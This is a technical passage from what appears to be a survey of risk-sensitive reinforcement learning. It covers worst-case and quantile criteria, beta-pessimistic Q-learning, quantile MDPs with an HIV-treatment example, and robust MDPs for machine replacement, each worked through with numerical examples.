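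In Heger's problem with γ = 1 and p = 1/90, suppose that the values start at 1,000 and the agent has already learned that the second step is worth 2. The first time it tries π's action and receives 314, the stored value drops to the target, 316. Further rewards of 314 leave it there, but the first reward of 44 lowers it to 46. Later good rewards cannot raise it, so the agent prefers μ, which is worth 312, from then on. It would do the same if the poor reward came once in 90 million trials instead of once in 90.

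An ordinary Q-learner with η = 0.1 and an estimate of 316 would lower its estimate to 289 after the same bad reward. If it kept trying the action and received only good rewards, the estimate would be back above 312 after 19 trials.

García and Fernández call the Q̂ value "essentially a lower bound on value", but this describes only the value at the end of learning. During learning, Q̂ approaches the worst case from above and includes only the disasters that have already happened to the agent. After 90 trials of π's action, there is still a 37% chance that the poor reward has never come up. If an outcome has a probability of one in a million, an agent that tries the action 10,000 times has about a 99% chance of never meeting it. Q̂-learning treats a rare outcome as impossible until it occurs, and is too cautious about it afterwards. García and Fernández point out that, in practice, an agent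 that explores at random has to visit a dangerous state before it can label it as dangerous, and some of those visits damage the agent or leave it unable to recover.

### The α-value

Heger's less extreme criterion, the α-value, is a quantile of a policy's return. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, describe it as an extension of worst-case control.

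The α-value seems to have been introduced without an algorithm. Heger's abstract lists dynamic programming methods, which compute a policy from known transition probabilities, and Q̂-learning, but both are for the worst-case criterion. García and Fernández give update rules for Q̂-learning and a later variant, but none for the α-value.

One reason for the gap is that worst cases add up across steps but quantiles do not. Adding worst cases lets Q̂-learning work one step at a time. If each of two steps can independently lose 100, the worst total is −200. If each loss has a probability of 0.6%, the quantile for each step at α = 0.01 is 0. But the chance of at least one loss is about 1.2%, so the quantile of the total is −100. An update that stored only the quantile of each next state would miss this. Later researchers found ways around the problem, including the method in *Q-learning for Quantile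 MDPs* (2024).

### Gaskett's cliff

The best-known evidence against Q̂-learning is an experiment that Gaskett published in 2003. It used a stochastic version of the cliff world, in which chance also affects the result of a move. The cliff world is a standard test problem in which an agent has to cross a grid from a start square to a goal, with a cliff between them. In the usual version, each move gives a reward of −1 and stepping off the cliff gives −100. The shortest route runs along the edge, and a longer one stays away from it.

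García and Fernández report that Q̂-learning was extremely pessimistic in the cliff world when the agent always took the highest-valued action, and that this pessimism could do more harm than good. The agent learned to jump off the cliff from the start square.

Suppose that a fall ends the run, and that a careful walk to the goal takes 13 moves and has a 10% chance of ending in a fall somewhere after the first move. The walk costs at most 13 + 0.1 × 100 = 23 on average. In the worst case, however, the agent makes several moves and then falls, which costs more than 100, whereas jumping at once costs exactly 100. The worst-case criterion therefore ranks jumping above walking, even though jumping makes the fall certain, because it avoids the cost of the earlier moves.

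Gaskett also ran Q̂-learning with occasional random actions during learning, and it found a path very close to the edge. Neither behaviour is careful. A criterion that ignores how likely a fall is gives the agent no reason to prefer a route with fewer falls if every route can end in one.

A quantile criterion prevents the jump only if some route's total probability of a fall is less than α. With the figures above, the walk has a quantile of −13 at α = 0.2, so the agent walks. At α = 0.05, the falls are too probable to ignore, the quantile of the walk is below −100, and the agent jumps just as a worst-case agent would.

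Gaskett's own remedy was β-pessimistic Q-learning, which mixes optimism and pessimism in a fixed proportion β between 0 and 1:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[ r + γ( (1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′) ) − Q(s, a) ].

García and Fernández write the learning rate η as α, which is unrelated to the α of a quantile. Their printed formula omits the final −Q(s, a), which the update needs to move towards its target. At β = 0 the rule is ordinary Q-learning. At β = 0.5, halfway along the scale, Gaskett's agent was about as pessimistic as under Q̂-learning, but it did sometimes reach the goal, which is a modest improvement.

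The minimum in this formula is over the agent's next actions, whereas in Q̂-learning it is over chance outcomes. García and Fernández say that β = 1 gives the minimax algorithm, but the printed rule with β = 1 is not Q̂-learning. For example, a square on firm ground beside the cliff might have moves that always work, with walking on worth 90 and jumping worth −100. Q̂-learning values the square at 90, because the agent can walk on. The β-pessimistic rule values it at −5 when β = 0.5 and at −100 when β = 1, as though the agent might jump against its own interest.

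The rule can also fail to account for bad outcomes that occur by chance. In Heger's problem, the poor result is an immediate reward, and the rule averages immediate rewards just as Q-learning does. If the second step offers no choice, the maximum and minimum there are equal, so the rule values π at 311 + 2γ for every β. An agent using the most pessimistic setting would therefore still choose π.

A minimum over actions does make sense if someone else may choose the agent's actions. Bloembergen's *Reinforcement Learning for Critical Domains* presents joint work with Klima, Kaisers and Tuyls that uses the same target and interprets the weight on the minimum as the probability that an attacker chooses the next action. As that probability rises, the agent learns a safer policy. It can do so without experiencing an attack, which Q̂-learning could not, but its designer has to know or estimate the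 probability.

### Giving bad surprises more weight

In 2002, Mihatsch and Neuneier criticized the worst-case criterion as too restrictive because it takes account of severe but extremely rare events that may never occur. Their alternative keeps every outcome in the calculation but changes how strongly the agent reacts to each one.

Q-learning adjusts its estimate by a fraction of the surprise, which is the difference between the target and the stored value. Mihatsch and Neuneier multiply good surprises by 1 − κ and bad ones by 1 + κ, where κ lies between −1 and 1. At κ = 0 the agent is an ordinary Q-learner. As κ approaches 1, good surprises lose their influence and the agent becomes increasingly risk-averse.

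Heger's problem shows how this differs from a cutoff. The agent switches from π to μ when its value for π falls to μ's value, 310 + 2γ. At that value, the good surprises from π, each weighted by its probability, come to (1 − p)(G − 310) = 1 + 266p, and the bad ones come to 266p. They balance if bad surprises count

1 + 1/(266p)

times as much as good ones. If p is 1 in 90, the ratio is 1.34, which corresponds to κ of about 0.14, so even a slightly cautious agent prefers μ. If p is one in a million, the ratio is about 3,760, and only an agent with κ very close to 1 would give up the extra unit of expected return. An agent with κ = 0.5, which counts bad surprises three times as heavily, switches at p = 1/532. The switching point depends on the size of the possible shortfall as well as its probability: if the shortfall were 2,660 instead of 266, the same agent would switch at about 1 in 5,300.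 A quantile maximiser would switch at p = α in both cases.

García and Fernández object that such methods distort the stored values. When an agent learns with κ = 0.5, its values no longer estimate the expected return of its actions, and it may still be too pessimistic. The designer also has to choose κ, and a number that scales prediction errors is harder to explain to the people affected than a rule like "we ignore what happens less than once in a hundred runs".

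### Limits on the worst case and on the chance of disaster

Another way to soften the worst-case criterion is to use it as a constraint. Coraluppi and Marcus (1998), in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes*, choose the policy with the lowest expected cost among those whose worst possible cost stays within a bound. In Heger's problem, requiring a return of at least 100 selects μ, while requiring only 40 selects π. The constraint makes the policy more complicated, because the agent has to remember how much cost it has already incurred. If that cost is low, it can take more risk later.

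Coraluppi and Marcus prefer this to an older compromise that applies an exponential function to the total cost before averaging, so that high costs count for more. They give an example with three actions:

| Action | Possible costs | Expected cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 2, equally likely | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.01 with probability 0.98; 0.01 or 2.01 with probability 0.01 each | 1.01 | 2.01 |
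| 3 | 1.02 for certain | 1.02 | 1.02 |

At a mild setting, the exponential criterion picks action 2. Coraluppi and Marcus count this as a failure because action 1 is better both on average and in the worst case. But a quantile criterion with α = 0.02 also picks action 2, and the choice is easy to defend because action 2 costs 1.01 or less 99% of the time, whereas action 1 costs 2 half the time. Comparing only the averages and worst cases misses this difference.

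The mixed criterion's bound on the worst case still does not depend on probabilities. If every route across the cliff world can end in a fall, the bound either permits all the routes or rules them all out.

Geibel and Wysotzki met this difficulty in a grid world where all policies had the same worst outcome. The variance of the return did not help either, because heading for the dangerous states as fast as possible gave no higher variance than heading for the goal. They therefore used a chance constraint, which limits the probability of disaster. The designer marks certain states as errors, such as a chemical plant being hot enough that it may explode, and sets a maximum probability ω of ever entering one. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that keep this probability at or below ω.

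To learn that probability, Geibel and Wysotzki add a second signal, which is 1 when a run ends in an error state and 0 otherwise. The undiscounted sum of this signal over a run is 1 or 0, so its expected value is the probability of an error. The agent can learn this value with the same kind of update it uses for the return. Their algorithm scores each action by multiplying its expected return by a weight and subtracting its risk. The weight starts small and increases until raising it further would push the risk above ω.

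In the cliff example, a limit of ω = 0.15 permits the walk, which has a 10% chance of a fall, and forbids the jump, which is a certain fall. A limit of 0.05 forbids both and leaves the agent without a permitted policy, so the designer at least learns that the requirement cannot be met. A quantile maximiser with α = 0.05 would jump. The method also keeps the explosion out of the return, so nobody has to value human lives in units of the plant's yield. However, it does not distinguish a bad error from a worse one, and García and Fernández point out that the agent has to enter error states repeatedly to learn their probability.

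### When the worst case is the right criterion

Rawls's conditions for maximin, from the previous section, explain much of the difference between Heger's problem and Gaskett's. In Heger's problem, μ guarantees 310 + 2γ, and with p at 1 in 90, π can add only 4. An agent that cares little about 4 more units loses almost nothing by following the worst-case criterion. In the cliff world, no route guarantees an acceptable outcome, so the criterion only compares disastrous ones. The criterion is useful to an agent only if at least one policy has a tolerable worst case.

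The complaint that rare events may never occur also depends on how long the agent operates. Over 100 runs of π with p at 1 in 90, the chance of at least one poor return is 67%. The extra 4 units per good run make up for one poor return but not for two, so π does better than μ in only about 69% of such series, compared with 99% of single runs. At α = 0.05, the quantile of the total over 100 runs is 30,590 for π and 31,000 for μ, again leaving out the 2γ. An agent that maximises the quantile of each run separately therefore picks π every time, while one that maximises the quantile of the total picks μ. If a poor return also permanently disabled the agent, the case for μ would be stronger.

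All these figures require a known p. An agent that does not know the probabilities can plan for the worst of its models of the world, leaving out the least likely ones. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), an agent set to 95% pessimism considers the worst of the models that make up 95% of its beliefs.

The case for a strict minimum is clearest when there is an adversary, and Gaskett's criticism already excluded games against an opponent. If an opponent could decide when π gives its poor return, the 1 in 90 probability would no longer apply, and π would return 44 + 2γ every time. A quantile maximiser who had set α at 0.05 from past frequencies would then choose the policy that the opponent could hurt most.

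*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) applies this reasoning to an attacker who tampers with what an agent observes. The agent considers every true state that could have produced the altered observation, finds each action's lowest Q value among those states, and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. The paper rejects averaging over the candidate states because this "would mix a bad candidate with harmless ones", while the attacker can choose the bad one. An earlier method, pessimistic Q-learning, used the minimum both to choose actions and in the learning target, so its stored values assumed an attack at every later step. The 2026 method uses the minimum only to choose actions and returns to an ordinary greedy target for learning.

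## When to start HIV treatment: maximising a quantile over many steps

Heger apparently gave no method for finding the policy with the highest α-value. Li and colleagues supply one in their quantile Markov decision process (MDP), and they apply it to the decision of when to start HIV treatment. Antiretroviral therapy protects the immune system but may raise the risk of heart disease, so in their model an untreated patient can start it now or wait six months and decide again. An ordinary MDP finds the policy with the most expected healthy life, while the quantile version finds the one that secures the largest amount of healthy life with probability at least 1 − α.

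A planner who maximises expected return can work backwards from the last step and store one number per state. This method fails for quantiles because they do not add up across steps. Li and colleagues solve this by letting the quantile level change from state to state.

### Dividing α among the next states

Suppose a patient has an operation that leads to a complication with probability 0.05 and to recovery with probability 0.95. After a complication, intensive care gives 2 healthy years for certain, and no care gives none. After recovery, a standard drug gives 6 healthy years for certain, while a strong drug gives 10 with probability 0.92 and none otherwise. The patient wants to maximise the α-quantile of healthy years, with α = 0.10.

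The method treats α as a budget of probability that the patient may ignore, and divides it among the possible next states. If state i has probability p_i, then ignoring the worst share q_i of everything that can follow it costs p_i q_i. The score of each state is the best quantile that the patient can reach from there at level q_i, and the lowest score decides the result. A state with q_i = 1 drops out of the comparison, because the patient has chosen to ignore all of it. For an action a in state s,

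V(s, α, a) = max over q of min over i with q_i ≠ 1 of [ r_i + V(s_i, q_i) ], subject to Σ p_i q_i ≤ α.

Here r_i is the immediate reward for moving to state i, and V(s_i, q_i) is the value of the best action in that state. The table compares three ways to divide the budget of 0.10 after the operation.

| Share of the complication ignored | Share of recovery ignored | Score after a complication | Score after recovery | Lowest score that counts |
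|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 | 2 | 10 (strong drug) | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.079 | 2 | 6 (standard drug) | 2 |
| 1 | 0.053 | does not count | 6 (standard drug) | 6 |

The best division ignores the complication. This uses 0.05 of the probability that can be ignored and leaves another 0.05, which is a share of 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053 of the outcomes after recovery. The strong drug fails 8% of the time, which is too often to ignore, so the patient takes the standard drug and has at least 6 years with probability 0.95.

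Li and colleagues find the best division without trying every one. They start with every q_i at 0 and keep raising the q_i of the state with the lowest score, because that score limits the result. In the example, the first 0.05 of the budget goes to the complication and the next 0.076 to the failures of the strong drug. One pass therefore gives the answer for every α: 2 years up to α = 0.05, 6 years up to 0.126 and 10 years above that. The planner has to keep this whole curve for each state, because the calculation for an earlier step may use any point on it.

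### Why the policy has to remember the level

A patient who has recovered from the operation now has a level of 0.053 and takes the standard drug. A patient in the same health who never needed the operation starts with α = 0.10 and takes the strong drug. The best action therefore depends on the level as well as the patient's health. Li and colleagues add the current level to the state and, after each step, replace it with the q_i of the state the patient has reached. Choosing the next action then requires no other information about the patient's history.

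Xia and Pan set a target for the total return, find the policy with the smallest chance of missing it, and then adjust the target. At each step, they track how much return is still needed to reach the target, instead of a quantile level. With a target of 6 years and none collected so far, the standard drug always reaches the target and the strong drug misses it 8% of the time, so this method also chooses the standard drug.

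If the recovered patient went back to α = 0.10, the strong drug would look better, with a quantile of 10 years against 6. But a patient who planned to do this would have a 12.6% chance of ending with 2 years or less, and the quantile before the operation would fall from 6 to 2. This problem is called time-inconsistency, because the plan that is best at the start stops looking best later, although nothing unexpected has happened. Li and colleagues prove that it does not arise if one policy does at least as well as another at every level in every next state, because that policy then also does at least as well at the start. The strong drug does at least as well at 0.10 but not at 0.053, so it does not meet this condition.

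Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, take three responses from decision theory. A consequentialist chooses again at each step, using the original α. A resolute chooser makes the best plan at the start and keeps to it. A more elaborate approach is to look for a plan that is reasonably good at every stage. They use the resolute approach because a consequentialist can end up with a sequence of decisions that is worse in every respect.

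The recovered patient can fairly object that the complication did not happen, and that its earlier probability gives no information about how well the strong drug works. The resolute plan makes sense if the goal is to keep the promise made before the operation, as it might be for a hospital that has committed to a success rate. It is harder to defend to someone who only wants the best treatment from now on.

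A test problem from Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues shows how much a seller can lose by using a fixed level. The seller receives up to ten offers, one at a time, and loses each offer they reject. The first offer is 5, and each later one is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 24. At α = 0.1, the best plan is to hold out for at least 19, because the chance that all nine later offers fall short is (19/25)⁹, or about 8.5%, whereas holding out for at least 20 would fail 13.4% of the time.

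The planner in the experiment simplifies the problem by applying the same α in every state. The resulting policy accepts any first offer of 14 or more. Working backwards by hand with α fixed at 0.1 reproduces that threshold and gives a quantile of 13, six less than the resolute plan's.

### What happens in a written-off branch

To get that higher quantile, the resolute seller has to make some strange choices near the end. In the ninth round, with one offer still to come, the seller turns down 18 for a 24% chance of getting 19 or more. Few cautious people would do that. But the criterion ignores outcomes below 19, so once the seller misses 19, it makes no difference how low the sale is.

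The same thing happens to the patient with a complication. Under the best plan, the complication is among the outcomes the quantile ignores. The quantile is therefore 6 years whether the patient then receives intensive care or none, so the objective gives no reason to prefer 2 healthy years with care to zero without it.

It can even favour a harmful choice. Suppose the hospital also offers an experimental procedure that gives 6 years one time in a hundred and otherwise none. Li and colleagues' algorithm can set the level in a written-off state to 1, where the quantile is the best possible outcome, and it then picks the procedure. The method in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* finds the lowest level at which the original target is still within reach, which is 0.99 here, and also picks the procedure. This raises the overall chance of reaching 6 years from 95% to 95.05%, but a patient in that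 state gives up 2 certain years for an average of 0.06.

Maximising CVaR would rule this out. At α = 0.10, the CVaR of the whole plan is 4 years with intensive care, 3.03 with the experimental procedure and 3 with no care. A planner who wants to keep the quantile objective can choose the policy with the highest expected return among those that reach the highest quantile. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues' experimental planner breaks ties this way within each state, and applying the same rule to whole policies would restore intensive care. Without such a rule, planners should not use a quantile objective to decide what happens to people after things have gone wrong.

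### Taking a quantile at every step

A planner can also avoid time-inconsistency by replacing the quantile of the total return with a nested quantile. The planner takes a quantile at the last step, adds the reward of the step before, takes a quantile of the result, and repeats this back to the start. This method needs only one number per state, and a plan that is best at the start stays best. *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution* (2025) uses the nested quantile to avoid time-inconsistency for an investor who rebalances repeatedly.

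The nested score does not measure how likely any total is. In the operation example with α = 0.10, it ignores the strong drug's 8% failure rate after recovery and then the 5% chance of a complication, so it is 10 years, although the policy's true quantile is 2. The combined probability of the ignored risks can be much larger over a longer sequence. If each of ten steps has a 9% chance of disaster, a nested quantile at 0.10 ignores the danger every time, but the chance of at least one disaster is 61%.

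Nesting can also be too cautious. Suppose that each of two steps has an independent 12% chance of losing 100. The nested quantile at 0.10 counts both losses and comes to −200. Both losses occur only 1.4% of the time, so the quantile of the total is −100. Because nesting can err in either direction, an α chosen for its plain meaning, such as a 90% guarantee, no longer has that meaning.

Li and colleagues compared the two methods on randomly generated problems in which a player moves along a chain of states and collects rewards. The nested method found some useful cautious policies, but the player had to guess which setting would produce them. A single run of the quantile method gives the best achievable return at every level.

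### The HIV model

The HIV case adapts an earlier MDP by Negoescu and colleagues. It covers women in the United States with HIV, aged 20 to 90, in six-month periods. The state is either death or a combination of the patient's age, the time since treatment began and the CD4 count, a measure of immune strength in cells per cubic millimetre. An untreated patient can wait or start treatment, which then continues for life. Rewards are quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as only part of a year.

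Without treatment, the CD4 count falls by about 35 every six months. With treatment it rises, at first by 100 per period. The model also includes a multiplier of 2 for cardiovascular mortality. The table gives some of its other assumptions.

| CD4 count | HIV death within six months, untreated | HIV death within six months, treated | Quality of life, untreated | Quality of life, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
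| 50 or less | 16.18% | 13.56% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 100 to 200 | 5.49% | 2.01% | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 300 to 400 | 3.48% | 0.76% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Over 500 | 1.86% | 0.45% | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Early death is the natural outcome to ignore here. Take a woman with a CD4 count of 200 and α = 0.2, and consider only deaths from HIV. If she waits, her probability of dying in the next six months is 0.0549, and ignoring that outcome leaves her with a level of about 0.154 at the next decision. If she starts treatment, the probability is 0.0201 and the remaining level is about 0.184. If she stayed untreated and her risk stayed the same, the level would run out in the fourth period, so the quantile of her remaining life would be less than two years.

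Li and colleagues solved the model at α = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Older patients and those with high CD4 counts tended to delay treatment at all three levels, as in the original MDP. Patients with a lower α, whom the paper describes as more risk-averse, tended to start later. At a CD4 count of 200, for instance, a cautious woman of 60 would delay, while a less cautious one would start. The paper's explanation is that less risk-averse patients are more willing to accept the cardiac risk for the benefit to their immune system.

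This is hard to understand, because on the model's own numbers a cautious patient should apparently start treatment at once. For the 60-year-old, waiting six months raises the risk of dying from HIV by about 3.5 percentage points. Her better quality of life off treatment over that time is worth 0.03 QALYs, or about 11 days. Even if treatment doubled her risk of death from other causes, that would cancel out the benefit only if her ordinary risk were 3.5% per half-year, several times that of a typical American woman of 60.

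Li and colleagues also report that the recommended policies are unstable near the points where the action switches, and suggest that the structure of the rewards or the transition probabilities may be the cause. The example is good evidence that α can change a recommendation, but weak evidence about whether a more cautious patient should start treatment earlier or later. Since 2015 the World Health Organization has recommended therapy for everyone with HIV, whatever their CD4 count, so the example is not a guide to treatment.

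The levels also exclude far more than rare events. Even at α = 0.2, the criterion ignores the worst fifth of possible lives, and at 0.8 it ignores all but the best fifth. To see how much a patient could gain by maximising a quantile instead of expected value, Li and colleagues simulated 50,000 lives under the ordinary MDP policy for a 20-year-old with a CD4 count of 300 to 350. They compared each quantile of the results with the best achievable value for that quantile and found more room for improvement at the higher quantiles, which suit patients more willing to take risks.

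### Computing an exact quantile

With whole-number rewards of size at most R, Li and colleagues' algorithm takes on the order of

A × S × T × max(RT, S)

operations, where A is the number of actions, S the number of states and T the number of steps. The total return can take only about RT different values, so each curve of quantiles has at most that many jumps. The planner computes one such curve for every combination of action, state and step. With 2 actions, 20 states, 10 steps and rewards up to 10, the formula gives 40,000. Doubling the number of steps quadruples it.

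Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues nevertheless prove that computing an exact quantile is PP-hard in general, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP, including many difficult packing and scheduling problems. This holds even with two states and a single action, when the only task is to evaluate a fixed policy.

Their proof turns a counting problem into a quantile. Given a set of weights and a limit K, the counting problem asks whether at least M subsets have a total weight of K or less. The corresponding decision process tosses a fair coin for each weight and pays the weight on heads, so every subset is equally likely. (The proof divides all the weights by their sum to keep rewards between 0 and 1, which changes nothing essential.) With n weights, set

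α = (M − ½) / 2ⁿ.

The quantile is then K or less exactly when at least M subsets qualify. With weights 1, 2 and 3 and a limit of K = 3, five of the eight subsets qualify. When M = 5, α is 4.5/8 and the quantile is 3, which is within the limit. When M = 6, α is 5.5/8 and the quantile is 4, which is above it. A fast general method for computing exact quantiles would therefore also give a fast way to count qualifying subsets.

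Both results are correct because they use different measures of problem size. The formula for the algorithm's running time depends on R itself, while the hardness proof is based on the number of digits needed to write the problem down. Fifty 30-digit weights fit on one page, but R is then around 10³⁰, so the formula gives an enormous running time. The algorithm is fast when the rewards are small whole numbers.

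In practice, rounding usually avoids this difficulty. The HIV model has up to 140 half-yearly rewards, and rounding each to the nearest thousandth of a QALY changes their total, and therefore any quantile of it, by at most 0.07 QALYs. Li and colleagues also suggest storing each curve at a fixed number of levels, such as 10,000. This approximation needs more care when α is very small, because 10,000 evenly spaced levels cannot represent anything finer than 0.0001.

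### Learning when the probabilities are unknown

Work on quantiles in MDPs began with Filar, Krass and Ross (1995), who maximised a quantile of the long-run average reward and left the discounted total as an open problem. Xia and Pan point out that if every state can be reached from every other, the long-run average often settles at a fixed number, in which case all its quantiles are equal. Li and colleagues later solved the problem for total returns, but their method requires known transition probabilities.

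Gilbert and Weng had meanwhile proposed what they believed was the first reinforcement learning algorithm for a quantile. If the best achievable quantile were known in advance, the problem would be fairly easy, because the algorithm could maximise the probability of reaching it. Since it is not known, their algorithm learns the quantile and the policy together, at two different speeds. It needs only a ranking of the final results, not numerical rewards, and they tested it on a model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* Xia and Pan object that methods of this type can get stuck at a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

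*Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* removes the need for known probabilities by replacing the division of the budget with a random draw. After each step, the learner picks a level u between 0 and 1 at random and looks up the best quantile of the next state at that level. The update is

V(s, α, a) = α-quantile of [ r + γ max over a′ of V(s′, u, a′) ],

where both s′ and u are random. In the operation example, the draw gives 2 years with probability 0.05 (a complication), 6 years with probability 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.076 and 10 years with probability 0.874. The 0.10 quantile of these results is 6, the same answer as before.

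The learner estimates that quantile from experience. It raises its estimate by a step proportional to α when a result is above the estimate, and lowers it by a step proportional to 1 − α when a result is below. At α = 0.10, a downward step is nine times as large as an upward one, so the estimate settles where about one result in ten falls below it. The published algorithm smooths this rule to allow a proof of convergence. Like the quantile itself, the unsmoothed rule does not depend on how far below the estimate a result falls.

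A learner that converges in the long run may still perform poorly while it learns. Researchers measure this by regret, the total shortfall from the best achievable quantile over all the runs so far. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on regret for a learner that plans with the most favourable probabilities consistent with its data. The limit contains a factor of (2/κ)^(T+1), where T is the number of steps and κ is the smallest probability that any value of the remaining return can have. For κ = 0.1 and T = 10, this factor is about 2 × 10¹⁴, which makes the limit too large to be a useful guarantee.

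The 2026 paper by Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues replaces that factor and shows which part of the difficulty no algorithm can avoid. In the key example, one action returns nothing with probability α − ρ, every other action returns nothing with probability α + ρ, and each returns T − 1 otherwise. With α = 0.10, ρ = 0.01 and T = 11, the good action returns nothing 9% of the time and the others 11%. Their expected returns are 9.1 and 8.9, but their quantiles are 10 and 0.

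Someone who maximises expected return loses only 0.2 by confusing the two, and the harder they are to tell apart, the less a mistake costs. Under the quantile criterion each mistake costs the full 10, however small ρ is. Over N runs, with N large enough, any learner's expected regret in the worst such problem is therefore at least a constant times

(T / ρ) × √(AN).

Halving ρ doubles this minimum. The difficulty arises when an outcome's cumulative probability is close to α, and a designer who does not know the probabilities cannot choose α to avoid this.

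The paper's remedy is the smoothed quantile from the first section. With an averaging interval of 0.05 just below α, the good action in the example scores 2 and the others still score 0, so the score changes gradually with errors in the estimated probabilities. The algorithm narrows the interval as data accumulate, and once the interval is narrower than ρ, the smoothed and exact quantiles agree.

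That can take a long time. Under the paper's schedule, the interval is roughly α divided by the logarithm of the number of runs. With α = 0.10 and ρ = 0.01, the two quantiles are guaranteed to agree only after about 22,000 runs, and with ρ = 0.005 only after about 485 million. The proof that exact computation is hard also covers smoothed quantiles.

In the experiment with the seller, a simplified version of the algorithm had a total shortfall of 1.15 relative to an approximate optimum after 2,000 runs at α = 0.5, compared with 9.13 for a method that maximises expected return. At α = 0.9 the figures were 0.79 and 2.79. For α = 0.1, the cautious setting, the paper compares only expected returns. The method that maximises expected return did much better on that measure, with a shortfall of 15.73 compared with 229 for the simplified algorithm.

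Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, extend the random-level method to learners that adjust a policy directly. They note that the best quantile policy must use its own value estimates to calculate the current level at every step, which is hard to learn reliably when the estimates come from a neural network. They therefore make the policy depend only on the current state and use the quantile mainly to help optimise CVaR. A standard CVaR learner at α = 0.10 updates its policy from only the worst 10 of every 100 runs, whereas the quantile part of their method learns from all 100.

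## When to replace a machine: guarding against most models instead of all

Li and colleagues' HIV planner treats its transition probabilities as exact. A factory owner deciding when to repair a machine has to estimate the machine's transition probabilities from a limited record of wear and breakdowns. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in such estimates.

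Many researchers test remedies on a machine replacement problem from Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. In the version in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), the machine has eight working states, from new to worn out, and two repair states. In each period the owner either repairs it or does nothing. States 1 to 7 earn 20, state 8 earns 0, a normal repair earns 18 and a long repair earns 10. The discount factor is 0.8. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDP* (2020) gives these figures as costs of 0, 20, 2 and 10, which are the shortfalls from 20.

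*Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) uses Delage and Mannor's example of a factory with many identical machines. Luck averages out across the machines, but a wrong estimate affects all of them, so the owner can take expected values over outcomes and be cautious only about errors in the model.

### Planning for the worst model

In a robust MDP, the owner plans for the least favourable model in an uncertainty set. In general this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, showed that the standard methods for MDPs still work if the set has a property called rectangularity. Each state and action then has its own set of possible transition probabilities, P(s, a), and the worst choice in one place puts no limit on the choice in another. The planner can work one state at a time:

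v(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′) ].

Suppose the machine is in state 7, and the owner puts the chance that it moves to state 8 by the next period at 0.3 but thinks anything from 0.2 to 0.4 is possible. If the planner currently values state 7 at 90 and state 8 at 70, the worst probability is 0.4, and doing nothing scores 20 + 0.8 × (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70) = 85.6. With the owner's estimate of 0.3, it would score 87.2. The planner makes the same worst-case calculation for repair, keeps the better action and repeats the process until the values settle.

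Nilim and El Ghaoui reported in an earlier conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, that this protection adds almost no computing time. The extra time depends on the algorithm. Petrik timed one round of updates for an inventory problem with 200 states and actions. The ordinary update took 0.04 seconds. The robust update took 1.1 minutes with a general-purpose solver and 0.6 seconds with a specialised algorithm.

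### How separate worst cases add up

Rectangularity makes the calculation easy, but it also allows every estimate to be wrong in the worst direction at once. Suppose a machine earns the same amount every week until it fails, and it passes through eight stages of wear before failing. The owner estimates that each stage lasts 10 weeks on average. The error in each estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 weeks, and the eight errors are independent. The owner can keep this machine or trade it for one with an expected life of exactly 60 weeks.

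The best estimate of the machine's expected life is 80 weeks. With α = 0.05, the lower bound for a single stage is 10 − 1.645 × 2 = 6.7 weeks. A robust planner who uses that bound for every stage gets a total of 53.7 weeks and trades the machine in.

Each stage has a 1 in 20 chance of being at least as bad as its bound, so the chance that all eight are is 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion. The total could also fall to 53.7 weeks with some stages worse than their bounds and others better, but including those cases raises the probability to only about 1 in 600,000. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is 2 × √8 = 5.7 weeks, not 2 × 8 = 16, and the total has a 5% quantile of 70.7 weeks. An owner who wants 95% confidence should keep the machine.

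Many robust planners are even more cautious and want a set that contains all eight true values with 95% probability. To guarantee that, they can allow each stage only a 0.625% chance of falling below its bound. Each stage's bound then drops to 5 weeks, and the total drops to 40 weeks.

| Method | Expected life in weeks | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 80 | Keep |
| 5% quantile of the total | 70.7 | Keep |
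| Each stage at its own 5% bound | 53.7 | Trade in |
| Bounds that all hold together with 95% probability | 40 | Trade in |

The gap grows with the number of estimates. For n equally uncertain stages, adding up separate bounds overstates the shortfall by a factor of √n, so with 100 stages the robust planner would subtract ten times too much. Su (2025), in *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise describes rectangular models as tending to produce overly conservative policies, which earn poor returns when the model's errors are minor.

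An owner can be less pessimistic without assigning probabilities to the models. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, compute all the efficient compromises between performance under the best estimate and performance under the worst model. The owner can then see how much performance under the best estimate they would give up for each improvement in the worst case, but still has to choose a compromise.

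### Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion

Delage and Mannor's alternative is to apply the quantile criterion to the models. They look for the policy π and the largest number y such that

P( E(R | π, model) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − α,

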